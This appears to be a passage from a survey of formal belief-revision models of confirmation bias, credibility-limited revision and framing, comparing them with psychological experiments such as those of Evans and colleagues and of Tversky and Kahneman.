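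Papadamos and Gierasimczuk describe an agent that is biased toward a proposition *and believes it*, but their formal rule omits the belief condition, which is an important gap even in a model of stubbornness. If D(q) = 3 and the agent already thinks the valve is broken, it will still ignore the first two reports of a broken valve. When D = 2 for every proposition, as in the proof above, the agent resists confirming and contrary evidence equally, which is not what psychologists mean by confirmation bias.

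A closer model of confirmation bias would apply the threshold only when the agent currently believes the opposite of what it hears. This changes which problems the bias makes harder. In the machine example, an agent that starts with all worlds tied and receives only true reports always has the actual world among its most plausible ones. It never believes the opposite of a true report, so it never refuses one, and the bias has no effect.

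The bias still does damage where the agent has to start with a guess. Recall the infection example, with worlds u (only infection A), t (only infection B) and s (both) and positive tests p for A and q for B. The agent must again start by ranking u and t above s. Now let s be the actual world, and let the agent use conditioning or lexicographic revision with a threshold of 2 for reports it disbelieves:

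- If it starts out believing u, the stream "q once, then p for ever" leaves it there. It refuses q, and p agrees with what it already thinks.
- If it starts out believing t, the same happens with p and q exchanged.
- If it ranks u and t equally, the stream "p, then q once, then p for ever" misleads it. The first p makes it believe u, and it then refuses q.

So no prior lets the biased method solve this problem, although both unbiased methods can. Tying the threshold to current belief makes the model more realistic, but it still loses learning power.

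A fixed threshold also can't represent how strongly the agent believes something. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) describes a "tenacious Bayesian", someone who updates by the rules of probability but has a prior belief so precise that contrary evidence changes it only slowly. Suppose such a person gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that the valve works, and that each report is ten times more likely to be made if it is true than if it is false. Three contrary reports bring the odds down to even, and a fourth makes a broken valve more likely. To an observer, this looks like D(q) = 4. But two more reports that the valve works would raise the number of contrary reports needed from four to six, while under the stubbornness function they would change nothing. The same paper argues that this kind of resistance is consistent with rational updating, so an observer who sees only that someone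 needed four reports can't tell whether that person is biased.

The rule also requires more memory than unbiased revision does. An unbiased agent needs only its current plausibility order to respond to the next observation, while a stubborn agent must also count how many times it has received each observation. Two agents with the same order can therefore react differently to the same report if one of them has heard it before. Keeping an accurate record of evidence one refuses to use is odd, though people may do something like this when they say they'll reconsider if it happens again.

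Limited capacity can produce resistance without such a record. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (Compte, 2023) models agents deciding between two theories who have an incentive to censor weak evidence because they can process only so much information. Their threshold applies to each piece of evidence separately, so repeating a weak piece doesn't help it pass. Beliefs then tilt toward theories whose confirming evidence is strong, even if rare, and whose disconfirming evidence is weak but frequent. An agent with a stubbornness function has the opposite weakness, since it overlooks a single decisive report but accepts one that is repeated often enough. In Compte's model, agents who know how censoring shapes the evidence they receive are not misled by it.

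### Raising plausibility a little at a time

Under the stubbornness rule, a report has either no effect or its full effect. Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2008) had earlier developed a more gradual alternative in *Improvement Operators*. They replace the success postulate with the weaker requirement that the agent believes an observation after receiving it some finite number of times. The stubbornness rule meets this requirement too, but Konieczny and Pino Pérez also require every report to make a difference. If a world that fits the report was at least as plausible as one that doesn't, it must become strictly more plausible than the other.

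Their operator numbers the levels of the plausibility order 0, 1, 2 and so on from the top, with tied worlds on the same level. For each observation, it adds 1 to the number of every world in which the observation is false, then ranks the worlds by their new numbers. The comparison below shows how the prior w, t, s, r changes under this operator and under lexicographic revision with a threshold of 3 when the agent hears repeatedly that the valve is broken. Braces again mark ties.

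| Reports of not-q | Threshold, D(q) = 3 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | w, t, s, r | w, t, s, r |
| 1 | w, t, s, r | {w, t}, {s, r} |
| 2 | w, t, s, r | t, {w, r}, s |
| 3 | t, r, w, s | t, r, w, s |

Both agents reach the same order after three reports. The first agent remains convinced that the valve works until the third report, when it switches directly to believing that the valve is broken. The second becomes undecided after one report and believes that the valve is broken after two. The third report strengthens this belief by moving r above w. Konieczny and Pino Pérez prove that repeating an observation under their operator always ends in the order that lexicographic revision produces in one step, and that further repetitions do not change it.

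The agent's resistance comes from the order itself, so it needs no stubbornness function or set of counts. With the prior w, s, t, r, two levels separate the best world with a working valve from the best one with a broken valve, and the agent needs three reports to change its mind. Supporting evidence can widen this distance, and in this respect the operator resembles the tenacious Bayesian more than the stubbornness rule does.

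It also retains the effect of single reports. In the machine example with all worlds tied, one report of a broken valve puts t ahead of w. The endless reports of p that follow preserve this order because p is true in both worlds, and they push r and s further down. The agent therefore identifies t on the stream where the stubborn agent failed. But a single report can move a world only one level relative to another, and sometimes that isn't enough. When the patient has both infections and q arrives once before p repeats forever, an agent that starts with u and t tied above s ends up undecided between u and s. Other priors that work for the single infections also fail in this case.

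Gradual change helps most when the source keeps making mistakes. In *Truth-Tracking by Iterated Belief Change*, Schwind, Everaere and Konieczny (2026) study a variant in which each world has a running score. Every observation adds a fixed amount x to the score of each world in which it is false, and the agent believes that the actual world is among those with the lowest score. They call a source reliable if, at each step, the observation is more likely to be true in the actual world than in any other given world, by at least a fixed margin ε. Individual observations may be false and need not be corrected.

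For a finite set of worlds and independent observations, they prove that the probability that the agent believes in exactly the actual world tends to 1, whatever scores it starts with. At each step, the actual world's lead over a given rival grows by x, shrinks by x or stays the same, and on average it grows by at least xε. Random fluctuations grow more slowly than this average gain, so the lead eventually exceeds any fixed amount. With x = 1 and a margin of ε = 0.2, the chance that the actual world has gained no more than 10 points on a given rival is at most 61% after 100 observations and at most 0.03% after 500. In their simulations with 64 worlds and the same margin, agents that started with all worlds tied settled on the actual world in fewer than 50 steps on average.

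In the machine example, suppose that each report concerns the pump or the valve with equal probability and is correct 80% of the time. The actual world then fits a report 80% of the time and no other world fits more than 50% of the time, so the source is reliable with a margin of 0.3, and the agent that keeps scores will almost certainly find the truth. The stubborn agent's thresholds only delay the effect of false reports. Once all four possible reports have reached their thresholds, a stubborn agent using lexicographic revision believes the latest report about each part, so it is right about both parts only 64% of the time, however long it listens. A stubborn agent using conditioning soon rules out every world.

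Schwind, Inoue and colleagues point out in *Iterated Belief Change as Learning* that adopting each input in full is also a poor way to learn from noisy data. They used improvement operators to train classifiers, programs that sort examples into two categories. Each labeled example slightly changed the plausibility of similar cases. On standard datasets, the classifiers slightly outperformed Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method.

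## Refusing information that seems incredible

A stubborn agent with a threshold accepts a report after hearing it often enough. Logicians had earlier modeled agents that reject a report because of its content, no matter how often they hear it.

### Checking reports against a protected core

David Makinson, one of the three founders of the AGM model, proposed screened revision in 1997. The agent treats some of its beliefs as a protected core and checks each report against it. If the report is compatible with the core, the agent revises its beliefs to include the report and keeps the whole core. Otherwise, it changes nothing.

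In terms of worlds, let C be the set of worlds where all the core beliefs are true. When an observation p arrives:

- If p and C have at least one world in common, the agent believes whatever holds in the most plausible worlds of p ∩ C.
- If they have none in common, the agent keeps its current order.

In the machine example, suppose the core belief is that the valve works, so C = {w, s}. The agent refuses the report that the valve is broken, {t, r}. It accepts the report that the pump is broken, {s, r}, but can only conclude s, because r is outside the core.

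In *Credibility limited revision*, Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001) studied a more general kind of operator. The agent revises in the ordinary way by statements that count as credible and ignores all others. A weaker requirement, relative success, replaces the success postulate. It requires that, after receiving an input, the agent either believes it or has exactly the beliefs it had before.

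Without further conditions, an agent might find it credible that an animal is a red bird but not that it is a bird. Single-sentence closure rules this out by requiring that whatever follows from a credible statement is also credible. Disjunction completeness requires that if "a or b" is credible, then so is at least one of a and b. If there are finitely many worlds and no contradiction is credible, these two conditions ensure that the credible statements are exactly those true in at least one world in some set C. To see this, let C contain each world whose complete description is credible. Any statement true in one of these worlds is credible by the first condition, and any credible statement is true in at least one of them by the second.

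### What happens over a sequence

*Credibility-Limited Revision Operators in Propositional Logic* (Booth, Fermé and colleagues, 2012) adapted the idea to iterated revision. At each stage the agent has a set C of credible worlds, which includes all its most plausible ones, and ranks only the worlds in C by plausibility. If every world is credible, the agent revises in the ordinary way except when the input contradicts itself. *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (Sauerwald, 2024) points out that ordinary revision accepts such an input, while credibility-limited revision always keeps the agent's beliefs consistent.

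C can change as evidence arrives. Sauerwald, Kern-Isberner and Beierle (2021), in *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope*, restate a condition that Booth and colleagues considered for such changes. When the agent accepts a report, only worlds where the report is true may become credible. Suppose both parts of the machine are broken and C is {w, s}. The agent refuses the report about the valve but accepts the one about the pump. World r fits the accepted report, so the condition allows it to enter C. If it does, the agent will accept the next report of a broken valve and reach the truth. But the condition also allows C to stay as it was, in which case the agent never will.

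C can also shrink. Sauerwald and colleagues give the example of an agent that believes Karl the camel has one hump or two. It accepts that he has two, but may then refuse to believe that he has none. Conditioning behaves like this if we make the agent refuse any report that would delete all its remaining worlds. Such an agent never ends up believing everything. But if the first report about the valve is a false "it works", only w and s remain, so the agent refuses every later correction and its core consists of whatever it heard first.

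### A fixed core and a threshold on the same evidence

Sauerwald and colleagues also define inherence-limited revision, a variant in which C is the same in every state of the agent. We can compare such a fixed core with a threshold using two agents that use lexicographic revision and start from the prior w, t, s, r. One has the fixed core "the valve works". The other ignores the first two reports of a broken valve but responds to all other reports immediately. The valve and the pump are both broken, and the agents hear about them in turn.

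| Observation | Most plausible world with the core | Most plausible world with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| not-q (valve broken) | w | w |
| not-p (pump broken) | s | s |
| not-q | s | s |
| not-p | s | s |
| not-q | s | r |
| all later reports | s | r |

The agent with the core stays at s even if it hears each true report infinitely often, though that repetition is enough for an agent with a threshold to recover. An agent with a fixed core can't identify any world outside the core, whatever its revision rule and whatever stream it receives.

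If the core is true, though, the agent never refuses a true report, because every true observation holds in the actual world, which is one of the core worlds. The agent also has fewer worlds to consider, and it is safe from errors repeated often enough to pass any threshold, such as those of a faulty sensor that keeps reporting a broken valve. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk note that designers may sometimes build confirmation bias into a system on purpose. That would make sense when the core is true. However, the agent can't check whether its core is true, because it refuses the evidence that would show it to be false.

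### Doubt without acceptance, and acceptance after an explanation

An agent can take a middle course between fully accepting a report and leaving its beliefs unchanged. Garapa's *Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* is one of two independent proposals for this, and *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (Garapa, Fermé and Reis, 2023) develops it further. If a report is highly credible, the agent revises as usual. If the report has only low credibility, the agent gives up any belief that conflicts with it but doesn't adopt the report. The agent ignores reports with no credibility.

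After a report of low credibility, the agent's most plausible worlds are its previous ones together with the most plausible worlds where the report is true. With the prior w, t, s, r, a doubtful report that the valve is broken leaves w and t tied at the top. The agent still believes that the pump works and now has no opinion about the valve. One step of the improvement operator described earlier produces the same beliefs, but the two-level agent stays undecided however often the report is repeated, as long as it gives such reports low credibility. If t is the actual world, the agent never identifies t, but it no longer believes anything false.

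Sometimes people reject a claim at first and accept it once somebody explains it. Booth and Varzinczak (2026), in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, use the example "My five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today". This doesn't fit with anything the listener believes, so the listener puts it aside, but becomes willing to accept it after hearing that the King visited a local school that day. Credibility-limited revision with single-sentence closure can't represent this change, because if the lunch is incredible, so is every more detailed claim that implies it, including "the King visited the school and had lunch with my nephew".

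Booth and Varzinczak give each world a lower and an upper rank, where smaller numbers mean greater plausibility. When the agent receives a report, it keeps each world that fits the report and whose lower rank is no greater than the smallest upper rank among all the worlds that fit. Normally a world's lower rank does not exceed its upper rank, so the agent always keeps at least one world. But Booth and Varzinczak also allow "dissonant" worlds, whose lower rank is greater than their upper rank. If the agent can't keep any world, the report is destabilizing, and in one version of their theory the agent discards it as incredible.

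Suppose the world with a lunch but no school visit has lower rank 3 and upper rank 1, and the world with both has lower and upper rank 2. Both worlds fit a report that mentions only the lunch. The smallest upper rank is then 1, and both lower ranks exceed it, so the agent refuses the report. Only the second world fits a report of both the lunch and the visit, and it survives because its lower rank equals its upper rank. The agent therefore accepts the stronger claim after refusing the weaker one. Repeating the weaker claim would not have helped, because the ranks would have stayed the same.

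### Do people screen arguments?

The main psychological evidence that people have brought to bear on screened revision comes from studies of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In the best-known study, published in 1983, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard gave people arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They told participants to assume that the premises were true and to decide whether the conclusion necessarily followed. Some arguments were valid and others were not, and in each group some conclusions were believable and others were not. One valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion ran as follows:

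- No nutritional things are inexpensive.
- Some vitamin tablets are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some vitamin tablets are not nutritional.

Over three experiments, participants accepted 89% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of those with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, the figures were 71% and 10%.

Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Herman Veluwenkamp (2017) used belief bias to compare two formal models of reasoning, preferential logic and screened revision. In preferential logic, a conclusion follows from premises if it holds in all the most plausible worlds where the premises are true. They concluded that screened revision fits the evidence better, because participants seem mainly to be managing their beliefs in light of what they already know.

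To see where the models' predictions differ, we assume that the agent's core contains the negation of each unbelievable conclusion, and that premises compatible with the core don't change the agent's belief in the believable conclusions.

| Argument | Accepted | Preferential logic | Screened revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 89% | accept | accept |
| Valid, unbelievable | 56% | accept | reject |
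| Invalid, believable | 71% | accept | accept |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 10% | reject | reject |

The models differ only on the second row. Preferential logic keeps every conclusion of classical logic and can add more, because a conclusion that is true in every world where the premises are true is also true in the most plausible of those worlds. So a reasoner who follows preferential logic would accept the argument about vitamin tablets. An agent that screens its inputs would refuse the premises, because together they contradict its core, and would go on believing that vitamin tablets are nutritional. The models differ here only because the first reasoner accepts any premises, as the success postulate requires.

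The observed 56% is about halfway between the two predictions. Neither model explains the third row well either, since both predict that participants will accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but participants rejected 29% of them. If each answer followed either classical logic, preferential logic or screened revision, then screened revision would account for 44% of answers, because only it rejects the arguments in the second row. Classical logic would account for 29%, because only it rejects those in the third row, which leaves 27% for preferential logic. This shows that the data don't favor screened revision alone, but it isn't evidence for such a mixture, because we chose the shares to fit those two rows.

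A more basic problem is that judging an argument's validity is different from revising a belief. Participants had to suppose that the premises were true, not believe them, and nobody recorded whether they changed their minds about vitamin tablets. Someone can see that the argument is valid but still believe that vitamin tablets are nutritional and reject a premise. Someone who calls the argument invalid may simply have reasoned badly. Dutilh Novaes and Veluwenkamp could reply that participants don't follow the instructions and decide what to believe instead. This is plausible, but the acceptance rates alone aren't enough to establish it.

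The experiments also can't distinguish a protected core from a threshold, because each argument appeared only once. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to repeat the same unwelcome claim and measure belief in it each time. Experiments on sequences of evidence come closer to doing this.

### When the source may be unreliable

The models so far don't include sources, so an agent can find a report incredible only because of its content. In practice, an implausible report is also evidence about whoever made it, and it can be reasonable to trust that source less. Two probabilistic models formalize this.

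*Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning* (Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues, 2024) presents a model called BIASR, in which an agent has a probability for some hypothesis and another for the reliability of each source. When a report arrives, the agent updates both at once by Bayes' theorem, which makes the two beliefs depend on each other. For example, if a mechanic says that the valve works, either the valve works and the mechanic is probably reliable, or the valve is broken and the mechanic probably isn't.

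An ideal reasoner would keep track of all such dependencies, but for 300 yes-or-no questions it would have to consider about 10⁹⁰ combinations of answers. Storing a separate belief about each question takes only 600 numbers. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore assume that the agent processes reports one at a time and forgets the dependencies after each one. It keeps its new opinions of the valve and the mechanic, but not the link between them.

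This small loss can have large effects. In their simulations, reliable sources are right 75% of the time and unreliable ones 50%, and the agent starts out giving each source an even chance of being reliable. Take an agent with these assumptions and no initial opinion about the valve. One mechanic tells it five times that the valve works. A second mechanic then tells it repeatedly that the valve is broken. The agent's probability that the valve works develops as follows:

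| Reports received | Ideal reasoner | Agent that forgets the links |
|---|---|---|
| 5 "works" | 89% | 94% |
| 5 "works", then 5 "broken" | 50% | 81% |
| 5 "works", then 10 "broken" | 12% | 77% |

The first mechanic's reports make the agent confident about the valve, and partly because of this confidence, it comes to trust that mechanic more. It then judges the second mechanic by a belief it got from the first, without remembering where the belief came from. In the simulations by Pilgrim and colleagues, the same mechanism makes agents rate sources that agree with them as more reliable, prefer to consult those sources, and learn less from sources that disagree. Two agents with opposite initial opinions can also both become more extreme after receiving the same mixed evidence.

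Pilgrim and colleagues write that a source that keeps disagreeing with the agent will eventually persuade it, because an unreliable source in their setup sends noise rather than lies. That is true when the agent starts with their prior of 80%, but not here. After ten reports, the agent gives the second mechanic less than a 2% chance of being reliable, and its trust falls so quickly that further reports hardly affect its belief. Its belief that the valve works levels off at about 76%, however long the second mechanic continues. This comes close to a fixed core, except that the agent has rejected a source rather than a claim. A third mechanic, whom it has no reason to distrust yet, could still change its mind by repeating the same claim.

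Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, study an agent that forgets nothing but doubts what it has been told about its evidence. Somebody gives it a description σ of how likely each signal is in each state of the world. The agent trusts this description only to a degree τ, and otherwise expects signals to follow an alternative description ρ. It applies Bayes' theorem to the mixture:

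probability of state x after signal s ∝ prior probability of x × [τ σ(s given x) + (1 − τ) ρ(s given x)]

An agent with complete trust looks only at the ratio between the probabilities of a signal in different states, so the agent draws the same conclusion even if the signal becomes a hundred times rarer in every state. Noor and Yang prove that if we drop this property and keep their other conditions for Bayesian updating, we get exactly the agent above. They illustrate the difference with text messages asking for money. Such a message suggests that something is wrong if it comes from a family member, but it suggests a scam if it comes from an acquaintance, who would hardly ever ask.

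Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance the valve is broken. According to the manual, an alarm sounds with probability 90% if the valve is broken and 10% if it works. If the agent trusts the manual completely, the alarm raises its probability that the valve is broken to 50%. If it has only 90% trust in the manual, and otherwise expects the alarm to sound half the time whatever the state of the valve, the probability rises to 41%. Now suppose the manual gives probabilities of 0.9% and 0.1% instead. The ratio is still nine to one, but the same 90% trust now yields only 11%, because the agent attributes the surprising alarm almost entirely to the alarm not working as the manual describes. From outside, this looks much like a refusal to believe the alarm. Yet if the agent judges each alarm separately, with 90% trust in the manual each time, 17 alarms in a row would bring the probability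 past 50%.

The agent's doubt is reasonable if the manual might be wrong, but it produces a bias if the manual is right. With the more frequent alarm, the agent's probability that the valve is broken falls from 10% to an average of about 8.8% over alarms and silences. With complete trust, the average would stay at 10%. Noor and Yang call this bias confirmatory updating. They show that, in the two-state case, it arises when the true description of the signals is more accurate in both states than the alternative the agent has in mind. If the alternative is more accurate, the bias reverses and the agent gives too little weight to its prior.

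The two models also differ in how they explain why people with opposite opinions can each find support in the same mixed evidence. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper found this pattern among supporters and opponents of capital punishment who read the same studies. In BIASR, the groups need to differ only in their initial opinions, because each study consists of several points and readers lose trust in an unwelcome study as they read. In Noor and Yang's model, the pattern can't arise if both groups share the same alternative description. The groups must also have different ideas about how the evidence might be misleading. For example, each might suspect researchers of favoring the other side.

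## Framing as a narrowed reading of each observation

A stubborn or incredulous agent understands a report correctly but resists it. An agent can also accept every report and still go wrong by taking it to mean more than it does. Psychologists use "framing" for the way the presentation of information affects people's decisions. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk model this as a restriction on what the agent uses to revise its beliefs.

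### The framing function

The framing function FR gives each observation p a range of possible readings, FR(p). When p arrives, the agent revises by one reading x from that range:

R_FR(prior, σ followed by p) = R₁(R_FR(prior, σ), x), where x is in FR(p)

A reading is a proposition, which is a set of worlds, so FR(p) must be a set of sets of worlds. The printed definition instead makes FR(p) a single set of worlds. x would then be a single world, but a revision rule takes a proposition as input. In the machine example, FR(p) could contain the readings {w, t} and {w}. The agent would then take "the pump works" either as it stands or as "the whole machine works".

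This definition allows any reading, even one unrelated to the observation. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk require every reading to be a subset of the observation, so the agent accepts all the information in the observation but may add to it. They describe this as overconfidence because the agent treats the observation's margin of uncertainty as smaller than it is. For example, someone might read a thermometer accurate to within five degrees as if it were accurate to within one.

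Framing is static if the agent reads the same observation the same way every time, and dynamic otherwise. An engineer who assumes that anyone reporting on the pump has also checked the valve will misread every such report. A tired engineer may misread one report and read the next correctly.

### A misread report about the pump

Suppose t is the actual world, so the pump works and the valve is broken, and all four worlds start tied. The agent hears that the pump works, p = {w, t}, but reads this as {w}. It then hears not-q, and then p again, and reads both correctly. Braces in the last three columns mark ties.

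| Observation | Reading | Conditioning | Lexicographic revision | Minimal revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | {w} | w | w, {t, s, r} | w, {t, s, r} |
| not-q | {t, r} | no world left | {t, r}, w, s | {t, r}, w, s |
| p | {w, t} | no world left | t, w, r, s | t, r, w, s |

Conditioning permanently eliminates t at the first step. Under lexicographic revision, two correctly read reports are enough to make t the most plausible, and it stays so as long as the agent makes no more mistakes.

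Minimal revision recovers here too, but only because the correct reading of p comes after not-q. Suppose instead the agent misreads p once, then reads it correctly, and from then on hears only not-q. Under minimal revision, the correct reading of p changes nothing, because the agent already believes the pump works. The report not-q then lifts t and r together, and they stay tied forever. Under lexicographic revision, the correct reading of p moves t above s and r, so not-q then puts t alone at the top.

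If the agent *always* reads p as {w}, lexicographic revision fails as well. Each report about the pump puts w on top, and each report about the valve puts t and r on top, still tied. The reading {w} excludes both, so it can never break the tie. A prior that ranks t above r would help only if reports about the pump eventually stopped, because each one returns the agent to w.

Occasional misreading does less damage, but the damage continues indefinitely. Suppose the two reports are equally likely at each step and the agent misreads p half the time. With lexicographic revision, the agent will believe t two-thirds of the time and w one-third of the time in the long run. More evidence does not improve these proportions, because each new misreading outranks everything before it.

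### What framing does to learning power

Papadamos and Gierasimczuk conclude that framed conditioning and framed lexicographic revision are not universal, and that minimal revision is strictly more powerful than its framed version. The reason they give is that a reading may leave out the actual world, which turns a true observation into a false one. They also note that framing is harmless when an agent always reads each observation as it is, or happens to turn one sound and complete stream into another.

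Static framing that narrows even one observation to a non-empty part of it makes at least one world impossible to identify, for every prior and every revision rule that satisfies the success postulate. Suppose the agent always reads some observation p as a non-empty set x that leaves out a world v in p. If v is the actual world, p may recur forever. After each p, the agent believes x, which is false in v, so it never settles on v.

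The same framing can speed up learning in the other worlds. If both parts of the machine work, an agent that reads p as {w} finds the truth after one report, while an unbiased agent that starts with all worlds tied needs two. The agent in effect assumes that the valve works, so whether the framing helps depends on the actual world.

Under dynamic framing, an agent can more easily succeed by luck. Minimal revision can't solve the earlier problem of the patient who may have infection A, infection B or both, but an agent that happened to read every positive test as exactly the patient's true condition would be right after a single test. The claim that framing only weakens minimal revision therefore requires counting a problem as solved only if the agent succeeds under every reading that FR allows.

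Other people's correct readings may not help either. In *Truth-Tracking by Belief Merge*, Gierasimczuk and Skafte study groups in which each agent receives only part of the evidence. When all members use conditioning, the group pools its evidence by keeping only the worlds that every member still considers possible. They prove that such a group can learn exactly what a single agent using conditioning can learn, but the proof assumes that members read their evidence correctly. If one member reads p as {w}, that member rules out t, so the group does too.

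### If the misreading stops

Papadamos and Gierasimczuk call a stream fairly framed if the agent misreads it for only finitely many steps and then receives a sound and complete stream. They state that framed lexicographic revision is universal on such streams, and present this as a direct consequence of the theorem by Baltag and colleagues about lexicographic revision on fair streams.

A fair stream need not correct a narrowed reading of an observation. Fair streams, which Gierasimczuk and Skafte rename "self-correcting", contain the negation of every false observation. In the machine example, the negation of the reading {w} is "at least one part is broken", which nobody can report in a single observation.

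In the machine example, this does no harm. Once the misreading stops, lexicographic revision can identify the actual world from whatever order of the four worlds the agent is left with. The same holds for every problem where there are finitely many worlds and the negation of every observable proposition is also observable.

If negations are not observable, a single misreading can be permanent. Suppose the patient has only infection A, and the doctor reads the first positive test for A as showing both infections. This moves s, the world with both, above u, the world with only A, and no true test result can reverse that. The result about framing therefore requires negations to be observable, as the theorem about fair streams does.

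With infinitely many worlds, even observable negations may not be enough. Take an ornithologist who examines ravens one by one and knows that at most one of them is not black. Let b be the world where all ravens are black, and let nᵢ be the world where only raven i is not. Suppose b is the actual world. The ornithologist sees that raven 1 is black but reads this as "raven 1 is black, though some other raven isn't". Lexicographic revision then moves n₂, n₃ and all later worlds above b. Each further black raven demotes one of these worlds, but after any number of ravens, infinitely many still rank above b. Whatever the prior order was, the ornithologist will always believe that one of the unexamined ravens is not black, and no observation will ever contradict this belief.

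The theorem about fair streams applies if every misreading is a possible observation and negations are observable. The negation of a false reading is then a true observation, so it must appear after the full stream begins.

Minimal revision has no such guarantee, even for the machine. The stream on which t and r stayed tied contained only one misreading, yet the all-tied prior fails on it, and that is the only prior that works when the agent reads everything correctly. Baccini and colleagues connect this weakness under framing to their result that minimal revision can fail even when every error is later corrected.

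### Random misreadings

Papadamos and Gierasimczuk tested framed agents on the same kind of random problems as the stubborn agents. Their program replaced each observation in the sequence with a random, possibly empty subset of it. They conclude that the loss of information in framing can be fatal for conditioning.

A rough calculation shows why. If all subsets are equally likely, a reading includes the actual world half the time. Conditioning can succeed only if every reading includes it, and the chance of that over fifteen observations is 1 in 32,768. Even if the agent used the same reading each time an observation recurred, and six distinct observations were true, the chance would be 1 in 64.

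An empty reading is even worse for conditioning, because it deletes all the worlds at once. If an observation is true in three worlds, a random subset of those worlds has a one in eight chance of being empty. If all fifteen observations are like this, the chance of at least one empty reading is about 87%. Under lexicographic and minimal revision, an empty reading leaves no worlds to move, so the order stays the same and the agent in effect misses the report.

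Even if the program excluded empty readings, conditioning would keep the actual world in only about 1 in 4,400 such sequences.

Lexicographic revision should do much better. Suppose the actual world has four rivals, and each report has an even chance of being true in each rival. A random reading includes the actual world half the time and any given rival a quarter of the time. The agent ends up ranking the actual world as the single most plausible world in a little under half of all cases, compared with one in five for a guess. Longer sequences would not help, since the latest readings always count most. In the confirmation bias simulation, by contrast, many of the failures were only delays that longer sequences would have resolved.

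The simulation also models a harsh form of framing, in which agents misread nearly everything, at random, until the end of the sequence. An agent that misreads only one kind of report in one way would lose far less, but the simulation does not estimate how much less.

### Believing too much

A non-empty narrowed reading satisfies the success postulate, which sets a minimum for what the agent must believe after a report and no maximum.

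In *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision*, Booth and Hunter also change a report before the agent revises by it, but they weaken it. They group together worlds that the source is not competent to distinguish. The agent then replaces each report with the union of all the groups in which it could be true. If a mechanic can judge pumps but not valves, the groups are {w, t} and {s, r}. When the mechanic says that both parts are broken, {r}, the agent revises by {s, r} and concludes only that the pump is broken.

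A weakened report is still true if the original was, so an agent that weakens reports may learn too little, but a true report never misleads it. However, it can violate the success postulate because it doesn't fully accept what the mechanic said. The postulate therefore rules out weakening but allows framing, which is more dangerous because it can turn any true report into a false belief.

Other AGM postulates do limit what the agent may add. The inclusion postulate requires the new beliefs to follow from the old beliefs together with the new information. An agent that starts with all worlds tied and reads p as {w} violates this postulate, because its old beliefs and p together don't imply that the valve works.

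But inclusion applies only to beliefs, and framing can also cause errors below the top of the order. Suppose the agent starts with the prior w, t, s, r and uses conditioning. It already believes the valve works, so after reading p as {w} it believes exactly what it would have believed after a correct reading. It has violated no AGM postulate, but it has deleted t. The mistake shows only when the agent hears that the valve is broken, because it then has no world left.

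## Framing as different responses to equivalent descriptions

A framing function describes an agent that takes a report to mean more than it does. The experiments that made framing famous instead show that people who receive different descriptions of the same facts respond differently, even though both descriptions are accurate and easy to understand.

### The disease and the surgery

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programs. A group of 152 read these descriptions:

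- Program A: 200 people will be saved.
- Program B: all 600 will be saved with probability 1/3, and nobody with probability 2/3.

Another group of 155 read these:

- Program C: 400 people will die.
- Program D: nobody will die with probability 1/3, and all 600 with probability 2/3.

Programs A and C are the same, and so are B and D. Yet 72% of the first group chose A, and only 22% of the second group chose C. Each student saw only one version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have taken the certain option under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

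Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and each additional life counts a little less than the one before. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives a standard estimate in which a gain of x has the value x^0.88, and losses follow the same curve on a larger scale. If we use the stated probabilities, a one-in-three chance of saving 600 people is worth 88% as much as saving 200 for certain, and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 feels 95% as bad as losing 400 for certain. The theory therefore predicts that people will choose the certain option when they think about gains and the gamble when they think about losses.

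The other classic experiment concerned treatments for lung cancer. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had the disease and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some participants read how many people out of 100 survive:

| | Surgery | Radiation |
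|---|---|---|
| Live through the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports a study in which people chose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients survived each treatment, and others read the corresponding numbers of deaths, such as 10 during or soon after surgery and none during radiation. Of the 247 people who read about survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read about deaths. Experienced physicians were no less affected than patients.

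The positive wording made people prefer the safe option in the disease problem, but in the cancer problem it made them prefer surgery, which carries the greater immediate risk. *Numbers do not add up* (2021) calls this a reverse pattern. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that lowering the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% seems a bigger improvement than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%.

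The disease result has replicated well. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists four attempts, all successful. Kühberger puts the standardized effect size at about 0.6, roughly equivalent to raising the share of people who choose an option from 36% to 64%. A replication project at many laboratories and a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries both found effects of this size. These effects are smaller than the original. Across more than 40 studies with similar problems, 63% of participants chose the certain gain and 41% the certain loss, a gap of 22 percentage points compared with the original 50.

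The evidence for other kinds of framing effects is weaker. Kühberger finds very small and mostly insignificant effects for messages that stress either the benefits of doing something or the disadvantages of not doing it.

### Why one observation cannot have two effects

The model of revision used so far can't represent these results. "90 of 100 patients survive surgery" and "10 of 100 patients die" are true in the same worlds, so the model treats them as one observation. Two agents who start with the same plausibility order and share a revision rule therefore end up with the same new order, whichever description they hear.

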